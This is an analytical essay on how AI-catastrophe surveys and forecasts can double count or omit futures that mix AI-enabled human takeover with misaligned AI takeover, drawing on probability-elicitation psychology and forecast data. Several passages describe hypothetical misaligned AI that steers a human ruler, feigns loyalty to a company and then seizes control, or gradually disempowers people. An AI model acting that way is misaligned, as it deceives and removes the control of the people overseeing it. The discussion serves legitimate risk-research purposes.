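# Double counting and omission of mixed human-AI outcomes in estimates of AI catastrophe

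## How one future can be counted twice or not at all

Since 2008, researchers have asked experts and forecasters how likely advanced AI is to lead to a catastrophe, and people use the published percentages to argue about how large the danger is and where money should go. Two of these catastrophes differ in who ends up in charge. In a *misaligned AI takeover*, AI systems with aims their developers did not intend gain lasting control over human affairs. In an *AI-enabled human takeover*, a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting, unaccountable power. Either can cause *disempowerment*, in which humanity survives but lastingly loses the ability to decide its own future.

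Suppose a researcher puts one question about each to a panel:

- How likely is it that, by 2100, AI systems with unintended aims will have gained lasting control over human affairs?
- How likely is it that, by 2100, a person or small group will have used AI to seize lasting, unaccountable power?

It can be unclear whether a future is a human takeover or an AI takeover. For example, AI systems might put a human ruler in office. He signs the decrees, commands the army and believes that he governs, but the systems choose what he learns about the world and steer him toward decisions that serve their own aims. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher at Redwood Research, described nearly this case in an online discussion of coups. In his version, the AI systems are all but certain to prevail eventually, but for now they use a human leader because that is convenient for international politics. He asked whether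 this would "count as human takeover or AI takeover."

Such a future is a *mixed outcome*, in which a person or group holds power through AI systems that also pursue aims of their own, so neither label fits alone. A panellist who thinks of it can include its probability in her first answer, her second, both or neither. If she includes it in both and somebody then adds the answers, the result is *double counting*. If she leaves it out of both, assuming each time that it belongs to the other question, the result is *omission*. Readers cannot tell from the published percentages which she did, and nobody appears to have measured how respondents handle these futures.

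### What people do with the two answers

Eliciting a probability means turning what a person knows and suspects into a number. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan, in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), treats probability as a personal degree of belief, an idea he traces back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926. On that view, a respondent who answers 10% finds the event about as likely as drawing one of ten marked balls from an urn of a hundred. There is no record of past takeovers by advanced AI to check her answer against. An organiser can at least check that all the respondents have the same event in mind, and the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires a well-defined question for every method of elicitation. One test for the takeover questions is to imagine two observers in 2100 who know every fact about how the world is run.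 If they could still disagree about the right answer, the panel's estimates reflect uncertainty about what the question means as well as about the future.

People add the estimated risks of AI takeover and human takeover using AI to get the total chance of a takeover, and they compare the two to set priorities. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) assesses the risk that a small group, or even one person, uses advanced AI to stage a coup. Tom Davidson announced the report in a post, *AI-enabled coups*, where he called this risk "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* compares the harm each would do and concludes that a human takeover would plausibly be worse.

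One commenter under Davidson's post started from the opposite premise and argued that a human takeover might be good news if it were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and prevented one. This reasoning works only if the two events do not overlap, because a dictator whom AI systems steer has not prevented an AI takeover.

### Three kinds of mixed future

Sometimes both descriptions are true at once. A general might use AI systems to overthrow a government, after which no court, parliament or rival can constrain him. But some of those systems have aims that nobody intended, and they decide which reports reach him and what the next generation of systems will be like. The general has then seized unaccountable power, even though the AI systems have lasting control. Both can be true because control is not all or nothing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines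 control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It treats control as always relative to who is in control and at what level, so the general can control who goes to prison while the AI systems control the country's direction.

Legal authority and real power can also be split between two people. In the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a chief executive rules through secretly loyal AI systems while the president keeps his legal authority but has no real power. If AI systems with their own aims held that power instead of the chief executive, the president would be a ruler steered by AI.

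In other futures neither description is clearly true. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes states that drift away from human interests as AI systems do more of the governing. The systems draft and interpret laws until people can no longer follow them, and governments come to treat human input as a source of error or delay. The cabinet of such a state might still meet and sign whatever its systems prepare, while the systems work to preserve the state rather than to serve its citizens. It would be odd to say that the ministers seized power, since they staged no coup, and no AI system tried to take control either. This case fits Chin and colleagues' point that people can lose control without AI gaining it, because disruption alone can be enough.

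*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the AI systems that companies use internally, describes a corporate version in which governments come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations, and political power unintentionally collects around the company or the individuals who control its systems. The primer refers to those who might end up with government power as "AI systems—or the humans controlling them". A question that used this phrase would count a dictator steered by an AI once, but the answers wouldn't show whether the human or the AI was in charge.

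An AI takeover can also follow a human takeover. Daniel Filan described such a case to Davidson in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview. An AI company trains its systems to be secretly loyal to it and uses them to gain power, but the AI is only pretending to be loyal and takes over from the company. Filan hoped that this prospect would deter plotters, since a company head who is 95% sure he can trust his AI still has a 5% chance of hastening disaster. Davidson was not persuaded, because a company might have good evidence that its AI is not misaligned, and because he expects deliberately trained secret loyalty to become feasible before AI systems can scheme on their own. But he agreed that companies already worried about misalignment would hesitate to deploy their systems widely enough for a coup.

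The AI Futures Project team notes that the two stories, a chief executive with loyal AI and an AI that exploits him and later turns on him, "look basically identical from the outside". The right label therefore depends on the date considered. A panellist who thinks about the year after the coup will classify the future as a human takeover, and one who thinks about 2100 will classify it as an AI takeover. A third, who considers only whether each event ever happened, will say yes to both. The word "lasting" in the questions resolves the ambiguity if the company loses power within months, but helps much less if the company rules for thirty years first.

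### The addition rule and a worked example

Let A stand for misaligned AI takeover and B for AI-enabled human takeover. For any two events,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The overlap is part of both A and B, so adding the two probabilities counts it twice, and the last term subtracts the extra count. If A and B cannot both happen, that term is zero and plain addition is correct. The rule assumes that each event definitely either happens or does not. In the case of the cabinet that signs what its systems prepare, the overlap has no definite probability until somebody decides whether the words "takeover" and "seize" apply.

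Take an invented respondent who has made those decisions and believes the following:

| Outcome by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Pure AI takeover | 10% |
| Pure human takeover | 6% |
| Mixed | 8% |
| Neither | 76% |

Her list is a *partition*, meaning that its outcomes are mutually exclusive (no two can both be true) and exhaustive (one must be true). "Neither" is a *catch-all*, the "other" option that makes a list exhaustive. She puts the chance of some kind of takeover at 10 + 6 + 8 = 24%.

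The researcher, however, asked her only the two questions about takeover. She may give each question an *inclusive reading*, which covers mixed outcomes as well as pure ones, or an *exclusive reading*, which covers only pure ones. The same beliefs can therefore produce four pairs of answers.

| How she reads the questions | AI takeover | Human takeover | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inclusively | 18% | 14% | 32% |
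| Both exclusively | 10% | 6% | 16% |
| AI inclusively, human exclusively | 18% | 6% | 24% |
| AI exclusively, human inclusively | 10% | 14% | 24% |

The sum is 8 points too high if she reads both inclusively and 8 points too low if she reads both exclusively. The addition rule corrects the inclusive sum (18 + 14 − 8 = 24), but it requires the 8% overlap, which the researcher never asked for. With only the 18% and 14%, the researcher can conclude only that the total lies between 18%, if every human takeover is also an AI takeover, and 32%, if none is.

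Treating the events as independent gives an overlap of 0.18 × 0.14, or about 2.5%, and a total of 29.5%, which is still well above what she believes. There is also reason to expect more overlap than independence implies. Finnveden argued that anyone attempting an AI-enabled coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotter has to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to keep it in check when most people oppose the plot.

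If the respondent reads one question as including the mixed futures and the other as excluding them, her total is correct, but the comparison between the two risks depends on which question includes them. AI takeover looks three times as likely as human takeover if she counts them all as AI takeover, while human takeover looks like the larger risk if she counts them all as human takeover. A funder who ranks the two causes by her answers could therefore reverse the ranking even though her views had not changed.

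Suppose every member of a panel shares her beliefs, but half read both questions inclusively and half read both exclusively. The mean answer is (18 + 10) / 2 = 14% for AI takeover and (14 + 6) / 2 = 10% for human takeover. These sum to the correct total, 24%, because half the panel has double counted the mixed futures, the other half has omitted them, and the errors cancel. They cancel only at an even split. The means sum to 20% if a quarter of the panel reads inclusively, and to 28% if three quarters do. O'Hagan cites a question that statisticians ask about pooled estimates, "Whose probability distribution is this?" Here it is nobody's, since no panellist answered 14% or 10%. But a panel that gave mixed futures no probability, and put pure AI takeover at 14% and pure human takeover at 10%, would produce the same two means. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that respondents understood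 the questions in the same way.

Some forecasters exclude AI takeover when they estimate the chance of human takeover. Members of the AI Futures Project team gave between 2% and 20% for a chief executive using AI to become dictator, "conditional on avoiding AI takeover". Such an estimate is a share of only the futures without AI takeover, so it needs rescaling before anyone adds it to other estimates. Readers also cannot tell from the condition alone whether a forecaster has excluded mixed futures. If the invented respondent counts mixed futures as AI takeovers, 82% of her futures remain, and pure human takeover is 6/82 of them, or about 7%. If she does not, 90% remain, and her answer for human takeover could be as high as 14/90, or about 16%.

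Replacing two questions with four answer options is likely to change the probabilities people give. People assign more probability to a possibility when the question names its parts (the *unpacking effect*), and their answers shift toward an equal share for each option listed (*partition dependence*).

### Why medians do not add up

The panel example used means, which preserve addition. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) states that, for two mutually exclusive events, averaging the experts' probabilities for each event and then adding the averages gives the same result as adding each expert's two probabilities and then averaging the sums. Logarithmic pooling, another common way to combine experts' estimates, lacks this property. The median also lacks it, but surveys of AI risk often report the median because a few extreme answers have little effect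 on it.

Three respondents are enough to show the problem, even when the outcomes exclude each other completely.

| | Pure AI takeover | Pure human takeover | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 20% | 2% | 22% |
| Second respondent | 6% | 16% | 22% |
| Third respondent | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| Mean | 10% | 7% | 17% |
| Median | 6% | 3% | 22% |

The means sum to the mean total. The medians sum to 9%, while the median total is 22%, because the first two respondents agree on the size of the danger but disagree about its source. Adding medians can also overstate the total. If three people answer 10% and 0%, 10% and 10%, and 0% and 10%, the medians sum to 20%, but the median total is 10%.

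*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports answers from 75 AI safety and governance researchers, collected in August 2020. Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and gave probabilities to five scenarios and a catch-all, "other scenarios". The medians were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for the catch-all, so they sum to between 70% and 82.5%. Three of the five scenarios involved misaligned AI systems taking control. The medians for these three sum to at most 37.5%, but the median of respondents' own totals for them was 50%.

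In the same survey, the mean estimates were 15% to 18% for each of the five scenarios and 25% for the rest, which adds up to at least 100%. The means need not sum to exactly 100%, because the organisers asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. The organisers also acknowledged that the scenarios were not cleanly exclusive. Still, the shortfall of 17.5 to 30 points in the medians probably arises because medians need not sum to 100%, rather than because respondents left out some futures.

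## Psychological experiments on lists of possibilities, from 1978

Decades before anyone surveyed experts about AI takeover, psychologists found that the probabilities people assign depend on which possibilities a questionnaire lists and how it groups them. The experiments asked about subjects such as car faults, causes of death and the weather. Nobody appears to have repeated them with takeover scenarios, so applying the findings to those scenarios is an inference.

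### Fault trees with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram in which engineers sort the things that could go wrong with a machine into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used one for a car that won't start. It had six named branches, including the battery, fuel system and ignition, and a catch-all, "all other problems". Students estimated how many of 100 imagined failures belonged to each branch. They put 7.8% under the catch-all.

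Other students saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those faults now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to 46.8% if these students had shared the beliefs of those who saw the full tree, but they gave it 14.0%. Most of the probability of the removed branches went to the branches that remained, and the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. Experienced mechanics did better, but they raised "all other problems" only about half as much as they should have.

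The fault-tree experiments are the main experimental evidence for omission. If a survey of AI catastrophes has no option for mixed outcomes, they belong under "other", and respondents will probably assign too little probability to that category. When the answers must total 100%, the shortfall inflates the listed options. When a survey asks separate questions with no required total, the missing probability may go uncounted, although the experiments did not test that case.

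How to interpret a low probability for the catch-all category, "other", depends on why people neglect it. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of causes that the tree doesn't show (availability), they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility), or they may be unsure what each branch covers (ambiguity). Under the last explanation, a student whose tree has no ignition branch might remember ignition faults but count them under the battery, since both are electrical. Similarly, a respondent who gives "other" a low probability may have deliberately counted a dictator steered by AI as an AI takeover.

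Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that when they split one branch into two, people gave its faults more total probability. Adding detail within the existing branches had only small effects. So the number of separate answers people have to give seems to matter more than the amount of detail in the questionnaire.

### Why the parts outweigh the whole

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has some *support*, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. If exactly one of A and B is true, she judges

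P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A has three times as much support as B, for example, she gives A 75%.

Naming the parts of a possibility raises its support. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give the example of Joe, who may fly to Miami this year. "Joe will fly to Miami for business or for pleasure" describes practically the same event as "Joe will fly to Miami", but it may remind people of a reason they had overlooked or give more weight to one they already knew.

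Tversky and Koehler tested the theory on causes of death in the United States. Participants who estimated the probability that a death was due to natural causes gave an average answer of 58%. Others judged the parts of that category and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. Natural causes account for about nine in ten American deaths, so the higher figure was closer to the truth. When the parts add up to more than the whole, the answers are inconsistent, but the gap alone does not show which of them is wrong.

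The original theory assumed that two parts have the same support whether people judge them together, in an "A1 or A2" question, or one at a time. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky dropped that assumption in 1997, after finding that separate judgments tend to add up to more. For a possibility A with parts A1 and A2, the revised theory holds that

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2).

A survey can therefore raise the total by naming the possible causes in one question, and raise it again by asking about each cause separately. "Will AI lead to lasting disempowerment?" may get a lower answer than "Will misaligned AI, or people using AI, cause lasting disempowerment?", and that may get a lower answer than the sum of the answers to two separate questions. The second increase can occur even if no future fits both descriptions.

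The theory also explains why the probabilities a person gives to exclusive options can total more than 100%. Brenner and Koehler use the example of five films nominated for the Best Picture Oscar, one of which will win. Suppose a person sees equal support for all five, one unit each. When she judges film A, she compares it with "not A", which she considers as a whole instead of film by film. If she sees only 3 units of support for "not A" instead of 4, she gives film A a probability of 1/(1 + 3) = 25%. She does the same for each of the other films, so her five answers total 125%.

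When people compare just two films, the theory predicts that their answers add up to 100%, because there is no group of rivals to discount. Brenner and Koehler cite several experiments with this result, and conclude that totals above 100% for longer lists cannot come from a general bias toward whatever the question mentions. They also list studies of experts and laypeople, going back to 1974, in which answers for longer sets of mutually exclusive options totalled more than 100%.

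More evidence can make the excess larger. Participants in one experiment read a murder mystery and separately judged the guilt of each of five suspects. Their judgments added up to more when the story gave strong evidence against every suspect than when it gave little. Brenner and Koehler suggest that people who find one option compelling are less careful to consider the alternatives one by one. If this effect carries over to AI, separate estimates could add up to more as writers produce vivid, detailed scenarios for each kind of catastrophe, even if no scenario becomes more likely relative to the others.

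### The pull toward equal shares

The number of options affects people's answers even when they learn nothing from the list. In four studies, participants answered one of two wordings of the same question. For example, "Will Sunday be hotter than any other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while "Which day will be hottest?" suggests seven. The probabilities participants gave for Sunday leaned toward 1/2 with the first wording and 1/7 with the second.

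Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found the same partition dependence when people assign probabilities to a ready-made list of exclusive and exhaustive events, a common method in risk analysis. They suggest that a typical respondent starts by giving every event an equal share and then adjusts too little for what she knows. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model the result as a weighted average. With n options, it can be written as

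answer = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × own belief,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull toward equal shares.

Suppose a person believes that Sunday has a 16% chance of being hottest, and that λ is 0.25. She would answer 24.5% to the yes/no question and 15.6% to the question with seven options. An organiser who put both questions to similar groups could calculate λ and the underlying belief from the answers. The answers differ by 8.9 points and the equal shares (1/2 and 1/7) by 35.7, so λ is 8.9/35.7, or 0.25, and the belief is 16%. This calculation assumes that λ is the same for both wordings.

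On a single list, this pull toward equal shares cannot raise the total above 100%. The equal shares and the person's beliefs each add up to 100%, so any weighted average of the two does as well. The pull only shifts probability from likely options to unlikely ones. If each option is instead a separate yes/no question, every answer is pulled toward 1/2, and the total can exceed 100%. With four exclusive and exhaustive options and λ at 0.25, the total is 125%. With two options it is exactly 100%, as support theory also predicts.

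In the 2020 survey of AI researchers, the mean answers for the five named scenarios were all close to 16.7%, an equal share among six options. A strong pull toward equal shares would produce this result, but so would uncertainty about which scenario is most likely, and the two explanations cannot be told apart from the published means. The catch-all received more than an equal share, so these researchers did not obviously neglect it as the students with the fault tree did. Adding a "mixed" option to such a list would lower the equal share, which might also change the answers for the other options.

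Warning respondents or wording the questions carefully may not be enough. Prava, Clemen and colleagues found that people's answers stayed anchored even in carefully designed questionnaires, and they recommend correcting the answers afterwards with a model (*Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys for Continuous Variables*, 2016).

The effect also persists in markets. *How Psychological Framing Affects Economic Market Prices in the Lab and Field*, a 2013 paper by Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer and colleagues, reports experiments in which people traded claims on uncertain events, including basketball and World Cup results. Prices leaned toward an equal share for each option, and data from betting on horse races and economic statistics showed a similar pattern. When the prices of exclusive and exhaustive claims do not add up to 100%, a trader can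 make a sure profit, so trading tends to correct the total. But prices that add up to 100% can still lean toward equal shares, and betting against them carries risk.

### Exceptions and the effect of expertise

Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that naming untypical examples of an event can lower, rather than raise, the probability people give it. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from disease, apparently because the examples drew their attention to causes that seemed unlikely. Similarly, if a survey illustrates human takeover with a ruler whom AI secretly steers, respondents who find that far-fetched might give a lower probability than they would with no example.

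Support theory requires the judged probabilities of two exclusive and exhaustive options to total 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% for such pairs, and proposed an extension of the theory to account for them. Limiting a survey to two answers therefore does not guarantee that the estimates will total 100%.

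Knowledge of the subject helps somewhat. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the domain were less biased by missing branches of a fault tree, but still did not adjust completely. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How Subjective Grouping of Options Influences Choice and Allocation*, found weaker partition dependence among people with more relevant experience, but their participants were dividing money and choosing things to consume, not estimating probabilities.

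It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI researchers. A mechanic has seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start and learned what was wrong with them, while no researcher has seen an AI takeover. Researchers may know the scenarios well and so forget fewer of them, but they have had no feedback on how likely each one is.

### Tests on language models

People also use language models as forecasters, and these are easier to test because an experimenter can ask the same model a question in several forms without it remembering earlier answers. Li, He and Li (2026) did this in *Beyond Calibration* with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. They used 160 items with three possible labels each. In some items, a statement either followed from a passage, contradicted it or did neither. They told the models that exactly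 one label applied, so the options could not overlap.

Jev's probabilities for the three labels nevertheless totalled 114% on average when Li and colleagues asked about each separately. That is 38% per label, where consistency requires 33.3%. A pull toward 1/2 with λ at 0.28 would produce that figure, but it would also lower the average answer for "the label is not X" from 66.7% to 62%, and Jev's average for those questions was about 67%. Its error therefore looks more like a tendency to overestimate the probability of single labels than a pull toward 1/2, even though the total resembles those in the human experiments.

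Qwen3.8-27B did not show the excess. When Li and colleagues read its probabilities from the first word of its answer, it made the opposite mistake in 196 of 480 pairs, rejecting both a statement and its negation. Neither system showed the unpacking effect. Human results are therefore poor predictors of the direction of a given model's errors.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about future stock returns, with each question in a separate session. They measured inconsistency by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. Every model was inconsistent, with guaranteed profits ranging from about 0.2% to 20% of the amount staked. In one particularly inconsistent set of answers, a model gave 40% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges of returns but 81.7% to the two combined, which is more than their sum and the reverse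 of the causes-of-death result. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase inconsistency tenfold, so a model may answer questions about the same event differently for unrelated reasons.

Part of the problem is that models are asked each question separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) notes that they then have no mechanism for making their answers agree. Its example is a model that gives a candidate a higher probability of winning by at least 5% than by at least 1%, which is impossible.

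*When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) is the closest test of partition dependence. It merged some of the answer options in questions about images, then compared the probability models gave the merged option with the sum of the probabilities they gave the originals. Regrouping changed the models' answers. In models without extra training, it changed them least when they had put at least 90% on one option, which is far more certainty than takeover questions allow.

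Reasoning for longer may not solve this. *Latent Coherence* (2026) compared the probabilities that seven leading models gave for an event with the probabilities implied by their answers about its possible causes. The size of the mismatch varied about 4.5-fold between models and was unrelated to how long they reasoned. Larger mismatches went with less accurate answers, so checking consistency is useful when nobody knows the right answer, as with AI takeover. Checking can also be cheap, since the 3,360 queries that Li and colleagues sent to Jev cost less than eight US cents in total.

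### Two causes of a total above 100%

Forecasts on the site Metaculus for separate causes of catastrophe add up to more than 100%. Such a total can arise because the options overlap or because people overestimate options that exclude each other. The invented respondent from the previous section is an example of overlap. She put pure AI takeover at 10%, pure human takeover at 6%, mixed outcomes at 8% and neither at 76%. If she counts mixed outcomes under both kinds of takeover, she gives 18% for AI takeover and 14% for human takeover, and her answers add up to 108%. None of them is mistaken, and subtracting the 8% once gives 100%.

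If a researcher instead asks her separately about four mutually exclusive outcomes, there is no overlap to subtract. A slight pull toward 1/2, with λ at 0.08, still brings her total to 108%, so at least one answer must differ from what she believes.

When the answers add up to more than 100%, people often divide each one by the total. If the options overlap, this makes correct answers wrong. For example, dividing 18%, 14% and 76% by 1.08 reduces "neither" to 70.4%, which implies a 29.6% chance of some kind of takeover, although she believes it is 24%. If the options exclude each other, dividing makes the list consistent but does not correct the bias toward giving each option an equal share.

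With only two takeover questions, the total stays far below 100% and gives no warning. The two causes can also lead to nearly the same pair of answers:

| How the respondent answers | AI takeover | Human takeover | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts mixed outcomes under both, no pull | 18% | 14% | 32% |
| Counts only pure cases, λ = 0.19 | 17.6% | 14.4% | 32% |

In the first row she double counted the mixed outcomes. In the second she left them out, and the pull toward 1/2 raised her total to the same figure. A reader who subtracted 8 points for overlap would reach 24% in both rows, but only by coincidence in the second.

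Asking how likely it is that at least one of the takeovers happens, and how likely it is that both do, can help separate the causes. By the addition rule, these two answers should have the same sum as the original two. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes this rule among its general checks on language models' forecasts, and a researcher could apply it to people's answers too. A respondent who double counts passes, because 18 + 14 = 24 + 8. A respondent who thinks only of pure cases should say that the two cannot both happen. If the same pull affects her answer about "at least one", she gives about 22%, roughly 10 points below the sum of her original answers. The test would then reveal the overestimation, but not the 8% she left out, because all her answers exclude it.

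## Questions that list separate causes, from 2008

The oldest way to ask about catastrophe is to list the possible causes and collect a probability for each. This works for causes that are easy to tell apart, such as asteroids and volcanoes. But when a list includes both AI and the people who might use it, a single catastrophe can have two causes, and the organiser has to say which one to count it under.

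In July 2008, participants at a conference in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median probability estimates for eight causes at three levels: at least a million dead, at least a billion dead, and human extinction. For the "total killed by superintelligent AI", the medians were 10%, 5% and 5%. For all wars, including civil wars, they were 98%, 30% and 4%.

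The wording did not make the causes mutually exclusive. Nuclear wars had their own entry, at 1% for extinction, although every nuclear war is also a war. If a ruler's AI-run army killed a million people in a civil war, the deaths would count under war and arguably also under AI. But if the ruler and his AI systems took power without mass killing, no entry would cover the outcome, because every entry counted deaths. Several participants noticed part of this gap and suggested a totalitarian world government when Sandberg and Bostrom invited them to add risks.

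The eight extinction medians add up to 17.6%, just under the 19% median for extinction from any cause. But medians need not add up, and the sum includes nuclear war twice, so the close match is not evidence that the list was sound. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. They warned of "unpacking bias", which support theory explains.

Toby Ord's table in *The Precipice* (2020) avoids the problems of pooling because all the estimates are his own. He gives the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He puts unaligned AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made risks at 1 in 30 each, and "other anthropogenic risks" at 1 in 50. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage are at 1 in 1,000 each, and his total is 1 in 6, or 16.7%. Adding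 up the entries gives 19%, and treating them as independent gives 17.8%. Ord warns that the numbers don't quite add up, partly because of rounding and partly because of how risks combine. He also thinks each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, so the two-point gap means little.

Ord counts a lasting dystopia as an existential catastrophe, including one that a small group imposes on everyone else, but he gives dystopia no separate entry. A dystopia run by a tyrant with obedient AI therefore presumably belongs under "other anthropogenic risks". If the AI systems have their own aims and steer the tyrant, the same regime could belong under unaligned AI, which Ord considers five times as likely.

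### Forecasts of what would cause a catastrophe

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have been answering a conditional version of the list since October 2018. In the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), they assume that a global catastrophe occurs and estimate, in separate questions, how likely it is to be due to nuclear war, AI failure, biotechnology and so on. According to *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a summary of forecasts from two sites, a catastrophe in these questions is a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. It counts as an AI catastrophe if it results "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)".

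The word "principally" means that a catastrophe with two causes will usually count only once, under its main cause. But the main cause isn't always clear. If AI systems misread a radar signal and start a nuclear war, one forecaster could reasonably blame the AI and another the weapons. A different Metaculus question in the same summary, about AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, instead uses a "but for" test, which counts any event that would have been extremely unlikely without substantial AI involvement in the year before. If every question in the series used that test, the radar case would count under both AI and nuclear war, and a total above 100% would be correct.

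The AI question's title also conflicts with its resolution text, because the title refers to an AI "failure-mode" while the text requires only that the catastrophe result from deploying AI. If a dictator ordered his AI systems to kill a tenth of humanity and they obeyed, the systems would not have failed, so someone going by the title would answer no, but someone going by the text could answer yes. If the systems had steered him into giving the order, both would probably answer yes. If the dictator and the systems ruled forever without killing anyone, that outcome would not meet the definition of a catastrophe, so the series would not count it.

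The community's forecasts for seven causes add up to 132% in an undated tally. Later figures from the question pages, dated between June 2025 and June 2026, add up to about 111%.

| Cause, if a global catastrophe occurs | Undated tally | Later figure | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI failure | 34% | 25% | 468 |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 22% | 272 |
| Biotechnology | 27% | 22.8% | 225 |
| "Other risks" | 21% | 20.6% | 33 |
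| Natural pandemics | 11% | 9% | 77 |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 6% | 10% | 283 |
| Nanotechnology | 3% | 2% | 183 |
| Total | 132% | 111.4% | |

If a single forecaster believed that a catastrophe would have exactly one principal cause, her seven answers would have to total 100%, but no single forecaster gave these seven answers. On Metaculus, 468 people had answered the AI question by June 2026, while only 33 had answered the catch-all question about "other risks" when its figure was 20.6%. So at least nine in ten of the AI forecasters had probably never answered the catch-all. The first of them could not have, because Tamay (2021) opened that question in *Ragnarök Question Series* in December 2021, three years after the ones on AI, nuclear war and biotechnology.

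The total also depends on when the forecasts were recorded. The AI forecast was 30% when it had 384 forecasters on Metaculus, and 40% when *Probability of AI caused disaster* recorded it. Using 40% instead of 25% would raise the later total to 126%. The community forecast is also a median, so the figures need not add up, especially when opinions differ widely. When the AI forecast was 40%, a quarter of forecasters gave 15% or less and a quarter gave 75% or more.

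A slight pull toward 1/2 on each question would also be enough to raise the total above 100%. With seven exclusive options, a pull of strength λ raises the total to 100% + 250% × λ, so a λ of 0.05 gives 112.5% and a λ of 0.13 gives 132.5%. Both pulls are weaker than the 0.25 in the earlier example about the hottest day of the week. The total is therefore poor evidence that anyone double counted. But because it exceeds 100%, the seven figures are not shares of one whole, and a reader cannot conclude from the later figures that AI accounts for a quarter of all catastrophic risk.

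*Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, by the creator of the series, combines the forecasts using a version that gives more weight to forecasters with good track records. In September 2023 the forecast chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was 6.16% from AI, 2.86% from nuclear war and 1.52% from biotechnology. The chances for all seven causes add up to 12.7%. If the causes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 12.2%. The post gives about 17%, which cannot be right because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never higher than the sum of their probabilities. The 17% may be left over from an earlier version, as the post had been updated several times.

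A reader of the post had compared an earlier sum, about 14%, with a forecast of about 14% for a catastrophe from any cause, and asked whether forecasters assigned no probability to unknown causes. Others replied that different people had answered each question. One added that the causes do not exclude each other, because a nuclear war could cause a catastrophe in 2030 and an engineered pandemic another in 2060. This overlap is unrelated to mixed outcomes. Asking about the *first* catastrophe of the century would remove it, but would not settle how to classify a dictator steered by AI.

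Other forecasting questions separate AI disasters from human ones by who gave the orders. On Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly bet play money, traders have bet on whether an AI disaster will kill at least 100,000 people before 2029, excluding cases where the AI was following orders from an authorised human. Another market, on whether an AI disaster will cause a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030, includes misuse and stood at 32%. The first market's rule clearly excludes killings ordered by the human commander of a loyal AI army, but it is hard to apply to a dictator steered by his AI systems, because he authorises whatever they have led him to want.

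### What the people deploying the AI intended

Rob Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) came closer to distinguishing human takeover from AI takeover. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. They estimated the chance that the value of the future will be "drastically less than it could have been", first because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research, and then because of AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

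The second question excludes a tyrant whose AI obeys him, however terrible his rule, because the AI does what its deployer intended. It includes a ruler whose AI secretly pursues other aims, but only if this makes the future so much worse. If the ruler would have ruined the future anyway, his AI's disobedience did not cause the loss, and a careful respondent could exclude this mixed outcome.

A future in which too little research leads to AI that defies its developers fits both descriptions, so adding the two answers would count it twice. Bensinger asked both questions only in case the answers turned out very different. For someone whose answers matched the two medians, the chance of a future that fits at least one description could be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

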